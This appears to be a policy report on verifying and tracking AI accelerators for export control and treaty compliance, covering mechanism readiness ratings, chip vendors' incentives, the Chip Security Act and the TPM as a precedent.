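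*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes faster routes and their drawbacks. Software on the server is the quickest to install and the easiest to change. New firmware is harder to tamper with, but it needs a signature from the component's manufacturer, which may not be the company that designed the accelerator. A separate device could also plug into a spare slot in the server. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read a GPU's high-bandwidth memory directly, which would give such a device plenty of data to check. However, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked this access when the paper was written, so an owner would have had to choose between protecting the data and letting the device inspect it.

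Building the checks deep into an accelerator is the most secure option but the least portable. Engineers would have to repeat much of the work for each vendor, and outsiders would find the checks harder to audit. Petrie and Aarne want a design that works with different types of accelerator and adds little to the cost of a data centre. They roughly guess that developers would tolerate an increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances and 5% if regulations required it.

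In the best-known timetable for on-chip mechanisms, leading chip companies take 18 months to four years to develop them, and it takes four more years until enough chips have them. Ansari attributes this timetable to Aarne and colleagues. If companies started in December 2026, they would finish deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Aarne also worked on the estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for FlexHEG, so the estimates' rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

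If production keeps growing fast, old chips will make up a falling share of the world's compute. That would make a rule covering only the most advanced models easier to enforce, but it would help much less with a rule that uses a fixed compute threshold. Running at 30% of peak speed, one percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 could complete three training runs a month at the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order.

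A standard could deal with this by accepting different evidence for different generations of chips. New chips might sign their own reports, while older ones would need a serial number, an owner's declaration and occasional inspections. The standard would have to cover every large stock of old chips, since a developer trying to avoid the meter would look for hardware without one.

### Twenty mechanisms rated by readiness

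In a broader assessment published in April 2026, Ansari reviewed proposals from 2022 to 2026 and merged those that overlapped, which left 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI hardware. He rated each on a four-point scale and took the more cautious view where his sources disagreed. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a simple version may exist while a secure one doesn't.

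| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, on-site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registries, software-based location checks |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip meters, proof of training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches |
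| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, made without surveying a panel of experts. They are based on published work, so they don't reflect any progress that companies or intelligence agencies haven't disclosed.

Ansari also asks which mechanisms suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a treaty with an inspection body, and voluntary action by industry. Domestic regulators can do a lot with existing tools, such as billing records and the power to close accounts. He lists six core mechanisms for a treaty, but four of them (on-chip meters, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches) still require research and development. He therefore concludes that treaty verification depends most on the least mature technology.

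The conclusion holds for those four mechanisms but is a little too strong for the whole list. The other two core mechanisms are physical inspections, which he rates as deployable now, and supply chain controls, which are partly in place. A treaty could begin with these two and add hardware checks later. Such a treaty would at first give less assurance about what the chips were doing, and inspectors would need access that states may be reluctant to grant.

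Differences between vendors matter even for proof of training, a mechanism that seems to have little to do with hardware. A developer saves snapshots of a model during training, and a verifier repeats parts of the run to check that each snapshot leads to the next. But chips from different vendors can round numbers differently, so a verifier that repeated an honest developer's TPU run on Nvidia GPUs might get slightly different results. The verifier would have to use the same kind of chip or allow a margin of error, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within that margin.

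The readiness ratings aren't broken down by vendor. Much of Ansari's evidence about attestation and counters comes from the H100, so a mechanism that is close to ready on Nvidia's chips may be years away on a TPU or an Ascend. The mechanisms that work now depend little on who made the chip. A cloud company's billing records cover its TPUs as well as its GPUs, and an inspector can count both.

Ansari advises governments to pay for research on the missing hardware instead of passing laws that assume it exists. He also thinks they should start agreeing on standards for chip registries now. Those standards would have to define what counts as one chip. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, and each GPU contains two. AMD's MI355X has eight compute dies in one package. If each company counted in its own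 way, a registry's total could be wrong by millions even if no chips had been smuggled. Giving each finished package one serial number would avoid this and wouldn't require any new silicon.

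## Commercial and political obstacles to one standard

Chip companies could give each accelerator a single serial number without new silicon, and several already support parts of a common format for signed reports. But they have commercial reasons to hold back. A vendor whose chips are easy for a government to check may lose customers to a competitor whose chips are harder to check, and foreign buyers may assume that any check serves the US government.

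### Why no vendor wants to go first

Suppose two chip companies, A and B, each earn a profit of 100 from similar products. Adding a location check costs a company 5. Customers who account for 20 of each company's profit dislike the check enough to switch to a competitor without one.

| What the companies do | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adds the check | 100 | 100 |
| Only A adds it | 75 | 120 |
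| Both add it, and nobody else sells similar chips | 95 | 95 |
| Both add it, but an exempt competitor can supply every customer who objects | 75 | 75 |

Adding the check cuts A's profit by 25 whatever B does, from 100 to 75 if B has no check and from 120 to 95 if B has one. B faces the same choice, so neither adds the check voluntarily.

A law that binds both companies reduces the loss to 5, because customers who object have nowhere else to go. Both companies would still prefer no law, since 100 is more than 95. A company may therefore lobby hard against a rule it could easily live with.

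The law fails if an exempt competitor can supply the same customers. A and B each lose 25, the competitor gains customers worth 40, and the buyers who most wanted to avoid the check avoid it. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, made this argument against the Chip Security Act in a September 2025 letter. ITI warned that Chinese chipmakers could market their products as "tracking-free" and that American allies might then see them as the more private option.

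How much A and B lose depends on how many chips the competitor can make. If the competitor could serve only a tenth of the customers who object, A and B would each lose 2 instead of 20, and earn 93. ITI's reasoning is sound, but Huawei can't yet meet demand even in China, so for now the likely loss to Chinese competitors looks small. It would grow if China solved its shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

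The example also leaves out a possible gain. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, argues that without location checks BIS must either restrict exports broadly or approve more of them and accept more smuggling. With checks, it could approve more exports safely. Both companies might then earn more than 100 under a common rule, but only if BIS loosened its licensing.

### Nvidia's own system and the closed clouds

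Nvidia can go first more easily than its competitors because customers who want its scarce chips will accept conditions. It also has reasons to prefer its own system to a shared one. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Fleet Intelligence program customers install is open source, so anyone can read its code. But Nvidia runs the service that receives the data.

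If officials accepted Fleet Intelligence records as proof, a foreign data centre full of Nvidia chips could pass an audit in minutes while one full of AMD chips waited for an inspector. That would give buyers another reason to stay with Nvidia, as CUDA does, but a shared standard would remove this advantage.

On the other hand, going first now puts Nvidia at a disadvantage. Nvidia is also asking cloud companies to guarantee that restricted companies won't use its chips remotely, according to a CNBC report cited in World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. Customers who find these measures intrusive can turn to AMD instead. Nvidia would therefore gain something from a law that imposed the same duties on AMD and Google, even if it would rather the law accepted its own tool.

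Google and Amazon have less to gain from opening their designs to outsiders. The Chip Security Act would probably let them certify the chips in their own data centres, while an independent check could reveal details of their hardware, the size of their sites or their customers' business. For the TPUs that Google rents out, such a check would bring in little extra revenue to make up for the risk of disclosure.

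Selling TPUs to other companies gives Google more reason to support a common standard. A foreign company that buys TPUs outright can't rely on Google's certificate, and it may choose Nvidia if Google offers no other way to satisfy BIS. A common report would also be convenient for developers that use several brands of chip. But most early buyers of TPU systems are American companies, which don't have to pass an export audit for chips they use at home, so Google will face this pressure only when it sells more abroad.

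A regulator can avoid some of these conflicts by specifying what a check must achieve and leaving the method to each company. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommend this approach. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, said in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a check should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that BIS should at first accept any method that meets all four criteria. His team found that only physical inspections and timed replies from the chip currently meet them. Video inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, and inventory software fell short on security.

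To meet those criteria, Nvidia would probably have to make Fleet Intelligence's location estimate harder for customers to alter. AMD and Google could begin with inspections and add timed replies later.

### What the companies have said

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD among others, published its objections in March 2026. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* says that members oppose the diversion of their chips but "cannot support blanket mandates" for untested on-chip mechanisms. It adds that rushing such features into law could damage global trust in American chips. But on-chip mechanisms are only one option in the bill, which would also accept periodic audits.

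Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is one side's account of a private conversation, though Nvidia's tracking requirement of 30 November makes it more believable.

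Nvidia has also played down the smuggling itself. In October it called the diversion found by authorities and journalists a drop in the ocean compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia was referring only to detected cases. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that smuggled chips, including undetected ones, provide about a quarter of the AI computing power inside China.

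Nvidia has consistently opposed hard-wired off-switches. In August 2025, its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that hard-wired controls would be a gift to hackers. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. But it accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as tools for finding a lost phone.

Nvidia is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, so it now fits only half of that description. Nvidia now also supports legislation to give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. In July it had said the Remote Access Security Act could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

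Nvidia lobbied in 2025 against Senator Jim Banks's bill to give American customers first call on AI chips. Jensen Huang came to support the idea soon after his departure as chief executive, which lasted only 11 days. Banks reminded him of the lobbying at a Senate hearing in early December, and Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Huang said he didn't know the details of the bill. A company that changes position this quickly under pressure could change back when the pressure eases, which is a good reason to put the requirement into law.

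Foster told MIT Technology Review that he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before going online. Nvidia's objections to kill switches apply much more strongly to this plan than to location checks.

AMD has mostly acted alongside Nvidia. In September 2026 the two companies were seeking changes to the Chip Security Act and wanted the White House to press Congress over a separate bill on chip sales, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They argued that overly broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip development. A week later AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the AI industry should work together on safety (Stan, 2026, *AMD's chief says demand is outrunning supply*). That statement is much more general and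 doesn't commit AMD to any check on its chips.

Google and Amazon have been less visible in this dispute. Both belong to ITI, but a trade association's letter is weak evidence of what any one member would accept.

### Who supports the bill

Six companies that specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 in support of the Chip Security Act. They said it would make American chip companies more competitive and close gaps in the export controls, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. One signatory, GeoComply, advertises a location service for AI chip exporters in *Location verification for export controls*. If the bill passes, companies like these could sell their services to every chipmaker it covers.

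The tracking companies and the chipmakers, who face compliance costs, could each be right despite their financial interests, but evidence from people who sell neither chips nor tracking is more useful. Feldgoise's team simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. The result depends on the ranges the team chose, but it makes the tracking companies' claim that the checks are affordable more credible. It doesn't show that location reporting will make foreign buyers trust chips more.

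The support also crosses party lines. It comes from both the Center for AI Safety and Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation.

### China's questions about the H20

When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, it claimed that American AI experts had "revealed" location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips, according to *Nvidia warns of disaster*. A few days later, Nvidia published its post against kill switches in both English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted. Nvidia was addressing both the Chinese government, which suspected it of having built such controls, and the American government, where some politicians wanted it to build them.

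Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and by October it had barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's latest products, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Senate passes bill that forces AI chipmakers to prioritize sales*. It is impossible to say how much of the questioning reflected real fear, but a law that mentioned off-switches would strengthen Beijing's case for rejecting American chips.

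### Buyers in the Gulf, India, Europe and Southeast Asia

Buyers elsewhere matter more for a common standard, because they can still choose American chips and smugglers often route chips through their countries. Many have seen how quickly the US government can change the terms. The AI Diffusion Rule's import caps would have applied to India, the United Arab Emirates, Poland and Switzerland, among others, but BIS abandoned them within four months.

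American export policy toward the Emirates has also been confusing in 2026. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would move the country into a group of close partners, which would give the Emirati government and approved companies easier access to American technology. In November the remote-access rule introduced a new licence requirement for advanced chips going there, with an exception for deals solely among certain preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight. An approved company may notice little difference, but an Emirati start-up could reasonably be unsure what the rules will be next year.

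DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a commentary in an Indian technology magazine, argues that mandatory tracking would make countries doubt the reliability of American AI products. It proposes giving BIS more money and staff instead. The article focuses on American leadership in AI, so it says little about what Indian buyers want. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from a Washington think tank, also raises the question of whether built-in controls would preserve global trust. Both sides have offered mostly predictions. A survey of large buyers in Europe, India and the Gulf would be better evidence.

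Malaysia's position suggests that foreign governments do not simply want less American oversight. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs so that Malaysia can help prevent illegal re-exports. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* also reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia and three of its neighbours as the American rules tightened. A government in that position may accept checks if they restart shipments, particularly if it also sees the results.

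The halt also shows that Washington can already cut off future supplies without putting anything in the chip. A location check adds little to that power, but an off-switch would add a great deal, because it would let Washington disable chips that a hospital in Dubai or a bank in Warsaw had already bought.

### Checks that buyers can inspect

Supporters of location checks reply that a check can be narrow enough to give the US government very little data or control. A timed exchange carries no customer data, and the rules could forbid the channel it uses from accepting commands that slow or stop the chip. Outside experts could confirm this if the vendor published the code, and a company could run its own test before buying.

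Foreign governments could also run part of the system. If Malaysia operated the landmark server for chips in Johor and shared each result with BIS, it would learn about a missing shipment at the same time as BIS, and BIS couldn't collect anything that Malaysian officials hadn't seen. Either government could compare the results with import records. But BIS would have to trust a server it didn't control, so it would probably want a second one in another country.

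Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that large-scale tracking needs reliable international cooperation, and that such cooperation doesn't exist. This is fair about China but too pessimistic about countries like Malaysia, which has its own reasons to want the information.

None of these safeguards would deal with the fear that Washington will stop selling. Only stable export rules could do that.

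### How a security chip became standard in PCs

Rival computer companies have already adopted the same security hardware, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM is a small chip, or a protected part of a processor, that stores a computer's secret keys and can sign a record of the software the computer started. It works much like the root of trust in an accelerator.

AMD, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the industry group that has developed the TPM specification since 2003. For years many PC makers left the TPM out of cheaper models or sold it switched off. In 2007 the US Defense Department told its purchasers to buy new computers with a TPM where available, which gave makers a guaranteed but limited market. Microsoft did more to spread the TPM by requiring manufacturers to include the newer TPM 2.0 in new Windows 10 PCs from July 2016 and making it a requirement for Windows 11 in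 2021.

Microsoft succeeded because nearly every PC maker needed Windows, so a company that refused had no comparable product to sell. Microsoft's condition applied to all of them, as in the third row of the payoff table. The cost stayed low because several suppliers already made the TPM, and Intel and AMD had built its functions into their processors. Owners benefited too, because the TPM protects disk encryption keys if someone steals a laptop. Version 2.0 could also use Chinese encryption methods, which mattered because China had promoted its own security chip.

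Apple did not need Windows and built its own security hardware. Google and Huawei are in a similar position with accelerators because each controls its own chips and software.

A more serious limit of the comparison is that a TPM mostly protects the owner against thieves and hackers, while a location check protects a government against the owner. Buyers will demand TPMs for themselves but will need a reason to accept location checks. Even with willing owners and a dominant software company, it took 13 years from the group's founding for Microsoft to require TPMs.

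No single company has Microsoft's position in AI computing. The US government could require a common chip report in its contracts for cloud services, and Google would have a reason to comply because it is already aiming its confidential TPU at government agencies. But public contracts are a small part of the AI market. The hyperscalers buy enough chips to dictate terms to Nvidia and AMD, and their support for Caliptra, the open design for a root of trust, shows that they can agree on a specification. But they would probably ask for features that protect their own data centres, and those features may not include proof for a regulator.

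### Rewards in export licences

For exported chips, BIS comes closest to having Microsoft's power, because foreign buyers often can't get an advanced accelerator without BIS's permission. BIS could use that power to reward the use of checks as well as punish smuggling.

Customs agencies have done this for years. Nvidia's *Security and Compliance* lists its participation in CTPAT, a voluntary American cargo-security programme, and in a similar Indian one that started in 2011. Companies that meet the security standards get fewer inspections and faster border clearance, whatever they ship. The United States and India also recognise each other's approved companies, so neither has to impose its own system on the other's exporters.

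BIS's remote-access rule moved the other way in one respect, by abolishing the authorisation that let vetted foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, according to Holland & Knight. The main remaining advantages go to American-owned companies, preapproved parties in the Emirates and approved chip designers. They depend on who a company is, not on whether it buys chips whose location can be verified.

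In the payoff example, a vendor loses 25 by adding the check, whatever its rival does. If quicker licences for checkable chips brought in extra sales worth 30, vendor A would earn 105 with the check and 100 without it when B had no check, and 125 rather than 120 when B had one. Both vendors would then add the check without a law requiring it.

Some buyers would respond to such an offer. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules are "another hurdle" for customers who have already passed background checks. But if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helped them get approval, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it". He is one salesman with an obvious interest in faster approvals, but a reward would rely on that interest.

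BIS could offer the reward in the five countries where it now requires a licence for most shipments. A data centre in Malaysia might be exempt from the licence requirement if its chips regularly passed a check that met Feldgoise's four criteria and it accepted occasional inspections. Smugglers would still have to apply for a licence, and officials would have more time to examine their applications. The offer would do nothing about chips inside the United States, and it would be worth little to a buyer who could get enough Huawei chips instead.

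Whether the offer of faster licences helped to create a common standard would depend on its wording. If BIS accepted only Fleet Intelligence, AMD's and Google's customers would wait longer for their licences, and Nvidia's lead would grow. A published test, open to any vendor and run by a laboratory that no vendor owns, would give AMD and Google a reason to build their own checks.
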